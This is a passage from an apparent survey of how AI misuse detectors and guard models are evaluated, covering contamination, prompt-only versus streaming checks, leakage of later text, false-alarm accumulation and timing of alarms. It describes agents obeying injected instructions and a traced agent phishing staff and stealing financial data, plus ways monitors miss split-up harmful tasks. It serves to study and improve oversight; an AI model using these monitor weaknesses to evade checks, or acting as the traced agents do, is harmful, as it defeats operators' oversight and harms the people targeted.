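| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65 | 66 | 48 |

The probes put most pairs in the right order but blocked most of the harmless requests. This is possible because a pair's topic can raise or lower both scores. Suppose three pairs have these scores, with the harmful request first: 0.9 and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Every pair is in the right order. But a threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also flags two of the harmless ones, and a threshold high enough to pass all three harmless requests catches only one harmful one. A deployed detector never receives the other half of the pair, so it has to use one threshold for all requests.

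A better threshold would not have fixed this. When Schwarz chose the threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. More complex classifiers trained on the same broad data flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests at their own thresholds, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

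The same probes flagged at most three of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. A low false positive rate on XSTest may therefore depend on the detector's training datasets, and it does not mean the detector will allow legitimate work on dangerous subjects.

Activations do contain the information needed to separate the pairs, and the detectors' broad training data was a large part of why they had trouble doing so. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on some of the pairs and tested on others had an AUROC of at least 0.980 and an average error between 4% and 11%. On two further collections of pairs, their AUROC was at least 0.930.

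Word counts complicate this conclusion. A word-count classifier trained on the broad data had an AUROC of only 0.535 on the pairs, so the original probes had learned something beyond vocabulary. But one trained on the pairs reached 0.955, so the pairs must contain surface cues of their own, possibly verbs such as "analyse" in the legitimate requests. A language model wrote the requests, and Schwarz alone labelled the pairs. A second model later agreed with 94% of the labels across all the collections, but judged the two requests to be similarly phrased in only 72% of pairs.

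### New prompts and the question of contamination

Outsiders rarely know everything in a guard model's training data. If that data included a public test set, or something close to it, the model may have memorised the answers, a problem called contamination.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that contamination may explain the large drops, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

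About 500 of the public prompts are benign, compared with ten of the new ones, so accuracy measures something different on each set. This difference does not explain Qwen3Guard's result, because Young's totals imply that its recall was about 90% on the public harmful prompts and between 29% and 36% on the new ones.

The wording is a more likely explanation. Most of the public harmful prompts are blunt requests or well-known jailbreaks, while many of the new ones present the request as business or research. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. An honest vendor could ask the same question, so some of the "misses" may be reasonable disagreements about the label.

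Another test supports this explanation. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) gave the same version of Qwen3Guard 1,100 harmful requests, about 680 of them newly written or generated. It caught 94.9% of the harmful requests in strict mode and flagged none of the 300 benign ones. Even if all its misses were new requests, its recall on the new requests would be above 91%. The harmful requests were plainly harmful, so Qwen3Guard can evidently recognise blunt requests it has not seen before. Contamination could still have raised its score on the public jailbreaks. To find out, a tester could write new prompts in the same style and compare recall on the two sets.

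Granite-Guardian's small drop is weak evidence that it generalises well, because its score was low on both sets, and a detector that does equally badly on old and new prompts also shows a small drop. It correctly flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. The other 38% or so apparently received no readable verdict. Sometimes the model answered the request instead of classifying it.

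### General models against specialised detectors

*BELLS-O* succeeds BELLS, a benchmark whose results favoured general models. In tests from early 2025, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised detectors with six general models simply prompted to classify each request as harmful or benign. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, and flagged 1.5% of benign ones. The best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself a prompted general model (GPT-3.5) and flagged 18.9% of benign requests.

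Of the detectors tested in BELLS, LLM Guard most clearly depended on surface cues. It caught about 80% of harmful requests inside a jailbreak, but in nine of 11 harm categories it caught none of the harmful requests made directly. According to the accompanying post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, some detectors flagged everything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The overall BELLS score left out harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so it did not penalise these false positives.

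The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised systems. LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard were built to find jailbreaks and injections, not blunt requests. GPT-4 also helped label the data, and human reviewers checked only the harmful and borderline labels, which may have made GPT-4's false positive rate look lower than it was.

By June 2026, specialised detectors had caught up with general models on direct requests. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems and found no significant difference in recall between Qwen3Guard and the best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose recall was 93.5%. Specialised detectors were typically about five times faster.

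General models did better on jailbreaks. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests with jailbreak wording, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Lakera Guard had the highest recall, at 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 86.4% and flagged 12.5% of them. An operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt, whatever it asks for, would count many of those false positives as correct. On prompt injections, two specialised detectors beat every general model, although the general models were told to check for harm, with no mention of injections.

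The instructions given to a detector can affect its performance as much as the choice of model. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four sets of instructions. Its recall on hidden injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%.

Shortcuts can also affect general models not trained on the test. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model came first by a wide margin, with a recall of about 97%, but another Mistral model had generated part of the test data. When the researchers had an unrelated model paraphrase those requests, the small model's recall fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They concluded that the small model had picked up traces of the other Mistral model's writing style.

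### Checks for a sound test

A sound test holds out whole sources, and holds out related sources together. Fomin's probe caught 71.1% of AdvBench and HarmBench combined when each was left out of training in turn, but only 44.6% when both were left out at once. For a guard model with undisclosed training data, the tester has to write new prompts instead and keep them private. Some should be as blunt as the public ones and others should use new framings, so that the tester can trace a drop in recall to its cause.

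Testers also need to remove near-duplicates across all the datasets. In Fomin's pool, 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset, and all of these were benign. Holding out one dataset does not help if copies of its prompts remain in another. The search for duplicates should compare meaning as well as wording.

The third check is a baseline classifier that uses word counts and is trained and tested on the same data as the detector. If the baseline does almost as well as the detector, the test cannot show that the detector recognises intent. For agent sessions, the baseline should also use position and length.

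The test needs matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. If the data is split into training and test sets, both requests in a pair must go in the same set. The tester should report recall and the false positive rate at a threshold chosen in advance, because a detector can score the harmful request higher in most pairs and still block nearly every legitimate request. The tester should also run a classifier that uses only word counts on the pairs, since word counts alone can sometimes distinguish the harmful requests from the legitimate ones.

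## Letting the detector see only the text that has already arrived

The test sets described so far mostly contain finished texts, but a live detector has only the prefix, which is the text that has already arrived. A causal evaluation tests the detector on the prefix alone. "Causal" here refers to order in time, not to cause and effect.

Number the items in a trace x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, where an item can be a token, a sentence, a message or the output of a tool. The evaluation is causal if the score at each position t depends only on the items up to t:

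s_t = f(x₁, …, x_t)

The function f and all its settings have to stay the same for all traces. A tester can check that s_t depends only on text up to position t by deleting or replacing everything after t and scoring again. If s_t changes, later text has affected it.

The prefix-only condition applies to scores and alarms but not to labels or training. Annotators may read a whole trace to decide whether it was harmful. Developers may also train a detector on complete texts, as Li, Sheng and colleagues did in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025). During training, one component of their Streaming Content Monitor scores the complete reply, which helps the component that scores single tokens anticipate what comes next. They remove the whole-reply component before deployment.

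### Which decision the text can support

Testers commonly cut the text at one of three points, and each supports a different decision.

- *The request only, before any reply.* The operator can refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model or keep an agent from acting on it.
- *The request and the reply so far.* The operator can stop the reply, but cannot take back what the user has already read. *SentGuard* deals with this by holding each sentence back until it has checked it. The model writes the next sentence in the meantime, so in simulations at ordinary writing speeds the checks added only 36 milliseconds per reply.
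- *The conversation up to the current turn.* The operator can withhold the next reply, end the session or send it to a reviewer. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, also give their detector the reply that the model is about to send. It looks for the earliest turn at which delivering that reply would complete what the user needs to cause harm, even if each message looks harmless on its own.

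Results for different cut-off points do not belong in one ranking. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five ways of detecting prompt injections from a model's internal state. Four produce a score before the model replies, so an operator could use them to block the prompt. The fifth also uses activations from the reply, so its score supports only monitoring or delayed intervention, as Gupta and Tembey point out. On one of the two models tested, the fifth method had the second-highest AUROC, ahead of three of the four that produce a score before the reply.

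The correct label can change with the cut-off point too. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models and labelled 41,944 pairs of prompt and reply by whether the reply complied with a malicious intent. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any model, and only 18 prompts drew one from all seven. Prompt labels and reply labels agreed on just 50.5% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement arises because two of the source datasets label prompt injections rather than harmful requests. Even so, a detector that reads only the request cannot determine whether a particular model will comply.

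The same study measured how much seeing the reply improves detection. The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with replies and compared them by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing would score about 0.036. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.885 with the reply and 0.052 without it. That gap exaggerates the value of the reply, because the researchers trained the classifier with replies and then tested it without them. The other four scored 0.38 to 0.51 on the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the reply.

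*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) detects harmful requests after the whole request has arrived. It gives the request to a model and compares the probabilities the model assigns to a set of agreeing openings for its reply and a set of refusing ones. The "prefixes" in its name are these openings, not the part of a text that has arrived.

### A request in three pieces

Suppose a user sends a request in three messages: "Write to my sister's bank", "asking them to reset her password" and "without her knowing". Another user sends the same first two messages but ends with "as she asked me to", which makes the request benign. A detector might give these invented scores:

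| Text so far | Harmful request | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First two messages | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All three messages | 0.92 | 0.15 |

The two texts are identical until the third message, so any causal detector must give them the same scores until then. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector raises the alarm at the third message and only for the harmful request. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 triggers the alarm one message earlier, but for both users.

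Suppose a researcher averages the three scores of each finished request and assigns the average to every message. The harmful request gets 0.49 throughout and the benign one gets 0.23. A threshold of 0.4 then seems to tell the two requests apart at the first message, which is impossible because they begin with the same wording. Pairs with a shared beginning are therefore a good test for leaks, because if their scores differ before their wording does, the detector has used later text.

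Detectors that check every token have this problem with real text. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that blocks a reply at the words "how to overdose" when the passage is about preventing overdoses. In the paper's system, an alarm starts a second check, which predicts how the text will probably continue and then judges it again. The system stops the reply only if both checks find it unsafe. The second check is still causal because its prediction uses only the text so far. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, it cut the average over-refusal rate from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of jailbreaks that succeeded rose from 12.0% to 12.5%.

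### How later text leaks into a score

A refusal in the reply reveals that the request was probably harmful. According to *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, the median model refused 94% of plainly worded harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. A program that only searched the replies for refusals would therefore seem to detect harmful requests with 94% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Seeing the refusals inflates a detector's recall only on requests that the model has already refused. A tester who makes a claim about requests should therefore end the text before the reply begins. If the claim is about replies, a refusal is legitimate evidence.

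Averaging over the whole text has the effect shown in the example. It moves later evidence to earlier positions, so detection looks both earlier and more accurate than it is. Dividing each score by the highest score in its own trace, or subtracting the trace's mean, causes the same leak less visibly. Testers can use running averages instead, and take any constants for normalisation from the training or calibration data. *AERIC* (2026) describes a probe that monitors a reply in this way. Its smoothed score is

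m_t = 0.3 g_t + 0.7 m_{t−1}

where g_t is the raw score at the newest token and m_{t−1} is the previous smoothed score.

Features that summarize a whole agent session also leak later information to the detector. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* reports an AUROC of 0.990 for a detector of planted memories that used the full session, and 0.934 after the detector was retrained on 13 features that it could update as each tool call arrived. The higher figure is valid for an audit after the session, but only the lower one applies to blocking an attack in progress.

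The third leak comes from bidirectional encoders such as BERT, in which the representation of each word also depends on the words after it. If a tester runs an encoder once over the finished text and takes a score at each token, every score contains information from the whole text, which can make early detection look far better than it is. To prevent this, the tester has to run the encoder again on each prefix. Li and colleagues did this with ModernBERT, and its false positive rate was 9.3%, compared with 3.1% when it scored only finished replies. Most chat models process text from left to right, so a probe on their activations needs just one pass.

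The choice of where to cut a trace can also depend on text that hasn't arrived yet. If testers cut each trace at the sentence that annotators marked as the onset, they check the detector at the most revealing moment. This raises recall, and it lowers the false positive rate by skipping checks that might have produced false alarms. Cutting at a percentage of the reply has a related problem. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues found that their classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-reply performance after 30% of the reply, but nobody knows during a live reply when 30% of it has arrived.

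The remedy is to check on a schedule that also works live, such as every eight tokens or at each punctuation mark. *SentGuard* checks at punctuation marks, including commas, so its "sentences" average only about ten tokens.

Finally, researchers can leak later text through the settings they choose. If they pick the threshold, layer or amount of smoothing that works best on the finished test traces, all the results will look too good. A less obvious error is choosing the threshold on finished calibration traces, where the detector has only one chance per trace to exceed it. In live use the detector has many chances, so its false positive rate will be higher than the nominal rate. Researchers should choose settings by replaying the calibration traces prefix by prefix.

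They should also assign whole conversations to training, calibration or test before cutting them into prefixes, as *SentGuard* does. Otherwise, the training data may contain the beginning of a test conversation.

### Replaying a trace

A tester can turn a set of recorded traces into a causal evaluation as follows.

1. Record complete traces and keep them fixed, so that every detector receives the same text.
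2. Assign whole conversations to the calibration set or the test set.
3. Choose a schedule of checks that would work live, such as every token, sentence or message.
4. Clear the detector's memory at the start of each trace. At each check, supply only the items that have arrived and save the score.
5. Raise an alarm at the first prefix whose score exceeds the threshold. Later scores cannot cancel it.
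6. Count a harmful trace as caught if it triggers an alarm and as missed if it does not. Count a benign trace as a false positive if any of its prefixes triggers an alarm.
7. On a sample of traces, change the text after a check and confirm that the earlier scores stay the same.

The threshold in step 5 comes from first running steps 3 and 4 on the calibration set. Step 6 counts an alarm anywhere in a harmful trace as correct.

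Fixed recordings matter because language models can answer the same request differently each time. *AERIC* describes a test in which the model wrote all its replies without interruption, and the researchers then replayed the same replies to every detector. If each detector had monitored fresh replies, one might have scored higher just because the replies it received were more blatant. However, a recording cannot show what would have happened after the alarm, such as the user rewording the request.

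Any flagged prefix of a safe text has to count as a false positive because the alarm takes effect at once. With a threshold of 0.4, the system would block the honest user in the example at the second message, even though the full text, with its reassuring third message, would have received a low score. *SentGuard* accordingly defines the streaming false positive rate as the share of safe replies in which the detector flags at least one prefix.

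This rate can be much higher than the rate on finished replies. On StreamSafe, the test set built for *SentGuard*, WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4 when it judged finished replies. That score and the numbers of safe and unsafe replies imply a false positive rate of at most about 8%. When WildGuard checked the same replies sentence by sentence, it flagged at least one prefix in 45.2% of the safe ones, and Llama Guard 3 did so in 59.4%. StreamSafe includes the model's written reasoning, in which the model may consider a harmful reading of the request before settling on a safe answer.

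The SentGuard detector averaged a streaming false positive rate of 7.4% over five test sets and caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. Its developers trained it on partial replies, including some from StreamSafe's training split, whereas WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 were built to judge complete text.

It is less clear how much the partial replies helped. Adding them to the training data raised the share of unsafe replies caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardMix's test set. The researchers argue that this was more than a shift in threshold, because the detector also caught more unsafe replies at later sentences. But a lower threshold would have that effect too, and the comparison does not give either version's false positive rate.

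### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a benign session has n checks, and each has a probability p of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in the session is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% per check would interrupt about 39% of benign sessions if it ran 500 independent checks in each.

Real checks are not independent, because neighbouring prefixes share most of their text and tend to get similar scores. This lowers P. If the 500 checks behaved like 50 independent ones, P would be 4.9%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that P is at least p and at most np, whatever the correlation. In this example, P could range from 0.1%, if all the false alarms fall in the same few sessions, to 50%, if no session has more than one.

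The rate per check therefore does not determine the rate per session, and operators have to set the threshold on whole sessions. For each benign session in the calibration set, they take the highest score over all checks. They then apply the quantile rule from earlier to these maxima:

τ = Q₁₋α({max_t s_t(c) : c ∈ C})

Here s_t(c) is the score at check t of session c. C and α mean the same as before, but for whole sessions. The maxima already reflect the correlation between checks, so we don't have to estimate it. But the calibration sessions need to be about as long as real ones, because a longer session gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

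This method needs more benign data because each session now supplies only one data point, however many checks it contains. The earlier minimum of 2,995 benign items for a limit of 0.1% becomes 2,995 independent sessions. A limit of 1% needs 299 sessions, 5% needs 59 and 10% needs 29. With fewer sessions than the limit requires, no threshold qualifies, and Gao recommends leaving the alarm off. One of Gao's tests, on agents that use a web browser, had only 23 independent groups of benign sessions for calibration. The detector therefore had no threshold and could not raise any alarm, which is why it recorded no false alarms in that test.

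Another of Gao's tests had enough calibration data but still went wrong. It used AgentDojo tasks in which a tool output contained an injection. Just after the agent read that output, detectors had to predict whether it would carry out the injected instruction. The agent attempted each task up to ten times. If a detector raised an alarm on any attempt in which the agent ignored the injection, the whole task counted as a false positive.

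One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the threshold for a 5% limit on false positives, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the injection at least once. Three other detectors had thresholds meant to keep false positives below 10% of tasks, but the rate on the test tasks was 18.7% for one and 20.0% for the other two. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or more only about 0.2% of the time, so the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks. Session-level calibration accounts for repeated checks, but it cannot correct for this kind of change in the traffic.

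Operators can also require more than one high score before an alarm. Li and colleagues stop a reply once k of its tokens have exceeded the threshold. In the example with 500 independent checks, requiring two hits would lower the false alarm probability from 39% to 9%, and requiring three would lower it to 1.4%. Correlation between checks weakens this protection because false hits then come in clusters. The count also never resets, so a long benign reply can reach k gradually.

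The rule also lowers recall. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, their monitor's precision rose from about 84% to 98%, but its recall fell from about 99% to 91%.

### How partial text changes the results

Li and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of finished and partial text. They built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 replies with a label for every token. A language model labelled each sentence, and a program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers to judge complete replies, then ran the same classifiers on every prefix. For the prefix tests, they used validation data to choose the best k for each classifier.

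| Classifier | False positive rate, finished replies | False positive rate, prefixes | Recall, finished replies | Recall, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12.4% | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 92.3% | 98.4% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | – | 2.3% | – | 97.2% |

The largest of the ordinary classifiers had the most false positives on prefixes, so a bigger model does not solve the problem. Its results are close to those of flagging every reply to a harmful request, a very crude rule that would catch 98.8% of the harmful replies in FineHarm as a whole and flag 37.5% of the benign ones. The classifier may therefore have reacted to the subject of the request, which the opening of a reply often repeats, but the researchers did not test this.

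The Streaming Content Monitor, trained to judge partial text, avoided most of these false positives. On average, it stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens. It still has to read benign replies to the end.

The replay test in *AERIC* also favours a detector made for partial text, but the comparison is less fair. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer 320 harmful HarmBench requests without refusing, then replayed the replies. Within the first 64 tokens, their probe fired on 64.4% of the replies, compared with 21.9% for ShieldGemma, 14.4% for WildGuard and 10.6% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version.

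The researchers set their probe's threshold to allow alarms on up to 10% of safe replies in FineHarm, while the other detectors kept their default settings, which may be much stricter. The test contained no benign requests, so it cannot show how the detectors would compare at the same false positive rate. The probe fired on 57.5% of the replies within eight tokens. Eight tokens can hardly contain harmful help, and the probe's score includes a summary of the request, so the request probably triggered many of these alarms.

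*AERIC* also reports that the probe had a higher AUROC than Qwen3Guard on two sets of subtly harmful dialogue, 0.714 to 0.683 and 0.858 to 0.822. These figures use the score at the end of the complete reply, so they are not evidence of early detection. There is stronger evidence that the probe saves computation. It made replies 2.3% slower on average, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard and 217% for WildGuard when it checked every eight tokens.

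In agent tasks, the early text may contain hardly any evidence of harm. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 tasks in which a harmful goal is divided among steps that look like ordinary work. They gave guard models the description of the first step, then of the first two, and so on.

| Guard model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.11% | 11.61% | 22.04% | 27.03% |
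| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.30% | 5.28% | 11.46% | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.87% | 3.51% | 10.32% | 16.21% |

A good detector should let the first step of a harmful task pass if it is the same as the first step of a legitimate one, so the 4.11% is not simply a failure of Llama Guard 3. The 27.03% is more worrying, because by then Llama Guard 3 had the description of every step and still missed almost three quarters of the tasks. Feng and colleagues also report 34.95% after four steps, but only for the 1,296 tasks that have at least four, so the drop to 27.03% does not mean that Llama Guard 3 got worse when it received more text.

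The benchmark has no benign tasks, so some of the rise in these percentages may come from guard models flagging longer inputs more often. The guard models also read only the task descriptions, not what the agent did. When Feng and colleagues ran the tasks in the coding agent Claude Code with a Qwen2.5 model, a judge model found harmful behaviour in 33.5% of them after the first step. But the judge had been told each task's hidden goal, which is acceptable for assigning labels but is information a live detector would not have.

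More context does not always help a detector. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tests this on teams of agents in which an attacker has planted hidden text.

In this 2026 paper, one detector reads the run so far and another reads only the latest output. When both could use the length of the text, the detector reading only the latest output caught more attacks, 77.8% against 65.2%, mainly because the planted text made an output longer. When neither could use the length, the detector reading the run so far caught more, 44.4% against 30.4%. An early alarm can therefore come from a single conspicuous output rather than from evidence gathered over several steps. To find out which, a tester has to run a detector limited to the latest output on the same traces.

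## Scoring when the alarm comes

The replay procedure counts an alarm anywhere in a harmful trace as correct, which is too generous in two ways. If an agent emails stolen files to an attacker and the detector fires one message later, the alarm counts as a hit even though it came too late to stop the email. An alarm at the user's opening greeting also counts, although nothing harmful has happened yet and the alarm may be a coincidence.

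Random alarms raise recall more when harmful traces are longer than benign ones. Suppose a detector fires at random, just often enough to flag 10% of benign traces that are 28 messages long. Its recall on harmful traces of 42 messages would be about 15%.

To score timing, a tester has to mark where harm begins and decide how early an alarm may come. Researchers disagree about both.

### The harm window

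Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, look for harm in what an agent does, not in what it reads, because a harmful instruction does no damage until the agent acts on it. They mark three points in each harmful trace:

- *E*, the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action
- *O*, the first message in which it commits to the attacker's final goal
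- *X*, the first tool call at or after *O*, which carries out that goal

The harm window runs from *E* to *X*. If *t\** is the message at which the detector first raises an alarm, the interval metric is 1 when *E* ≤ *t\** ≤ *X* and 0 otherwise. Its average over the harmful traces is the share of timely alarms, and recall splits into three parts:

recall = early + timely + late

An alarm is early if it comes before *E* and late if it comes after *X*. As in the replay procedure, only the first alarm counts, and any alarm on a benign trace is a false positive.

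The benchmark has 6,219 traces and covers two kinds of attack. In 582 traces, the user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent on their own. Another 582 traces repeat these tasks with unrelated benign requests mixed in, and 583 benign traces contain ordinary multi-step tasks. A further 2,828 traces contain a prompt injection in a tool's output, which the agent obeys in 1,881 of them and ignores in 947. The remaining 1,644 are "refusal twins", which copy the beginning of a harmful trace and end with the agent refusing to continue.

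The user requests and the injections come from older datasets. Google's Gemma 4 generated most of the rest, including the tools' simulated outputs. The harm window has a median length of ten messages in the split-up tasks and two in the injection traces, where the agent usually follows the injected instruction immediately.

### One trace, message by message

One of the split-up tasks has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The user leads the agent to steal a company's financial data one request at a time.

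| Message | What the agent does | A first alarm here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Announces a search for the company's staff portal | Early |
| 14 | Drafts an email to staff that poses as a notice from the IT department | Early |
| 25 (*E*) | Announces that it will send the email | Timely |
| 32 | Sends it | Timely |
| 41–44 | Collects passwords from the replies | Timely |
| 51 | Logs in to the portal as an employee | Timely |
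| 67 (*O*) | Commits to sending the financial data to the attacker | Timely |
| 68 (*X*) | Makes the tool call that sends it | Timely |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

The start of the window is debatable. Pramod and colleagues treat the draft at message 14 as preparation, because an unsent draft harms nobody. Under a policy that forbids writing phishing emails at all, the harm would begin at message 14, and an alarm there would be on time.

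The window ends so late that an alarm at message 67 gets the same credit as one at message 25, although by message 67 the agent has deceived the staff, collected their passwords and broken into the portal. The metric shows whether the operator could still have stopped the final theft. A tester who also cares about the earlier damage should report how many messages passed between *E* and the alarm.

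### High AUROC with poor timing

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 detectors: 14 prompts for a general language model, two versions of Llama Guard 4 with different policies, and Qwen3Guard. The table shows results for five of the prompts on the split-up tasks, with Gemma 4 as the detector. The researchers set the thresholds for a 10% false positive rate using only 58 benign traces, and the actual rates ranged from 8% to 13%.

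| What the detector rates | AUROC | Early | Timely | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.904 | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation so far | 0.952 | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Suspicious quotations picked out in a first pass | 0.953 | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| The overall goal, given the whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
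| The overall goal, given only user messages and tool outputs | 0.945 | 90.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The detector with the highest AUROC caught almost 94% of the harmful traces but fired inside the window in fewer than 4%. Judging by the average lengths of traces and windows, an alarm at a random message would fall inside the window roughly 30% of the time. Almost all the alarms outside the window came before it.

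The paper's main results look better because they use whichever threshold gives the best timing on the test traces themselves. With those thresholds, the detector that rates quotations was timely in 50% of traces and the one that rates the overall goal in 17%. The researchers also ran three of the prompts on other models, ten in all. Rating the agent's latest action gave the best timing on every model, with 43% to 56% of alarms timely on the traces without mixed-in requests.

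Some of the early alarms are hardly mistakes. The detector that rates the overall goal also scores the user's messages, and it often fires on the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. That is close to the best time to warn an operator, but the metric doesn't count it as timely. When the researchers allowed alarms only on the agent's own messages, the share counted as timely rose from 17% to 41%.

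Of the 21 alarms examined that came more than one message too early, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or profiling a private individual. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one involved no harmful content. Most of the early column therefore reflects a disagreement about whether preparation counts as harm, and a tester who counts it would get much better results from the same alarms.

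The choice of what the detector rates matters far more for prompt injections. The detector that rates the agent's latest action had an AUROC of 0.985 and was timely in 94% of traces, while the one that rates the overall goal had an AUROC of 0.521, close to guessing. Every injection trace contains the malicious instruction, even the benign ones, where the agent ignores it, so a detector that reacts to the instruction cannot separate benign traces from those where the agent follows it.

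At a stricter limit of 2% false positives, five of the six main combinations of Gemma prompt and attack type had no usable threshold, because too many benign traces had top scores.

The detectors may also have picked up signs of how the data was made. Gemma had the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's messages for the split-up tasks. When the researchers had it rewrite 50 harmful traces without giving it the goal, one detector's AUROC after eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This suggests the detector wasn't relying on hints of the goal in Gemma's messages, but real tool outputs could still differ from simulated ones in ways that affect the results.

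### Traces that end in a refusal

A refusal twin has the same text as its harmful trace until the agent refuses, so a causal detector gives both the same scores up to that point. If the agent refuses at *E*, it never commits to anything harmful, and Pramod and colleagues count any alarm as a false positive.

By that standard, the detectors had many false positives. Those that rate the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these twins on most models, although their thresholds allowed false positives on only about 10% of ordinary benign traces. The detector that rates the overall goal flagged 82% to 99% of the twins on the nine models where it could meet the 10% limit. It also gave the refusal message an average score of at least 8 out of 10 on almost every model. A refusal that mentions suspected fraud makes the user's intent clearer, which raises the score even though the refusal has ended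 the danger.

Whether these alarms are wrong depends on what they are used for. An operator looking for malicious users would want them, because the user in a twin has made a series of requests that lead towards harm. But they don't help an operator decide whether to interrupt the agent, because it has already stopped.

### Marking the onset

Claude Opus 5 chose *E* for the split-up tasks. It read each trace without seeing the attacker's stated goal or the original dataset's label, and picked from a list of messages in which the agent announces what it will do next, so an alarm at the chosen message can still prevent the action. Its instructions were not to count public research or unsent drafts. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 traces, and the researchers left these out of the timing results.

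In a check of the labels on 40 traces, a second run of the same model chose the same message as the first in 37, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 27. Most disagreements between the two models were about whether an action was harmful rather than where it happened.

The labels also changed a lot between two rounds. Of 548 traces that had an onset in the first round, 212 kept it in the second, 294 got a different one, and 42 lost it because Claude found no harmful action. When the onset changed, it typically moved three messages later, which is a lot when the median window is ten messages long. No person labelled any of the traces, so nobody knows how closely either round matches human judgement.

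Single replies are shorter, but it is just as hard to say where harm begins. FineHarm labels individual words. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, reports that a manual inspection of these labels found substantial noise. It argues that a single word has no stable label because harm usually comes from how words combine. It also notes that most unsafe replies in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. A detector that merely reacts to the request can therefore seem to have found the harm quickly.

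Their own test, SingStreamBench, labels prefixes instead of words. A language model reads the first sentence of a reply, then the first two, and so on, until it judges the text unsafe. The last sentence added marks the onset of harm. Some test replies have a long safe opening before the harm, such as background information or answers to harmless questions. Others stay safe throughout or refuse a harmful request, and a good detector should raise no alarm on them. People checked the 210 samples in the core set, and a larger version has 2,428.

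The safe openings make a clear difference to the scores. The report gives a token-level AUROC, which measures how well a detector separates tokens in the unsafe parts of replies from those in the safe parts. Nine detectors scored between 0.946 and 0.957 on FineHarm, too close to tell them apart, but between 0.868 and 0.960 on SingStreamBench.

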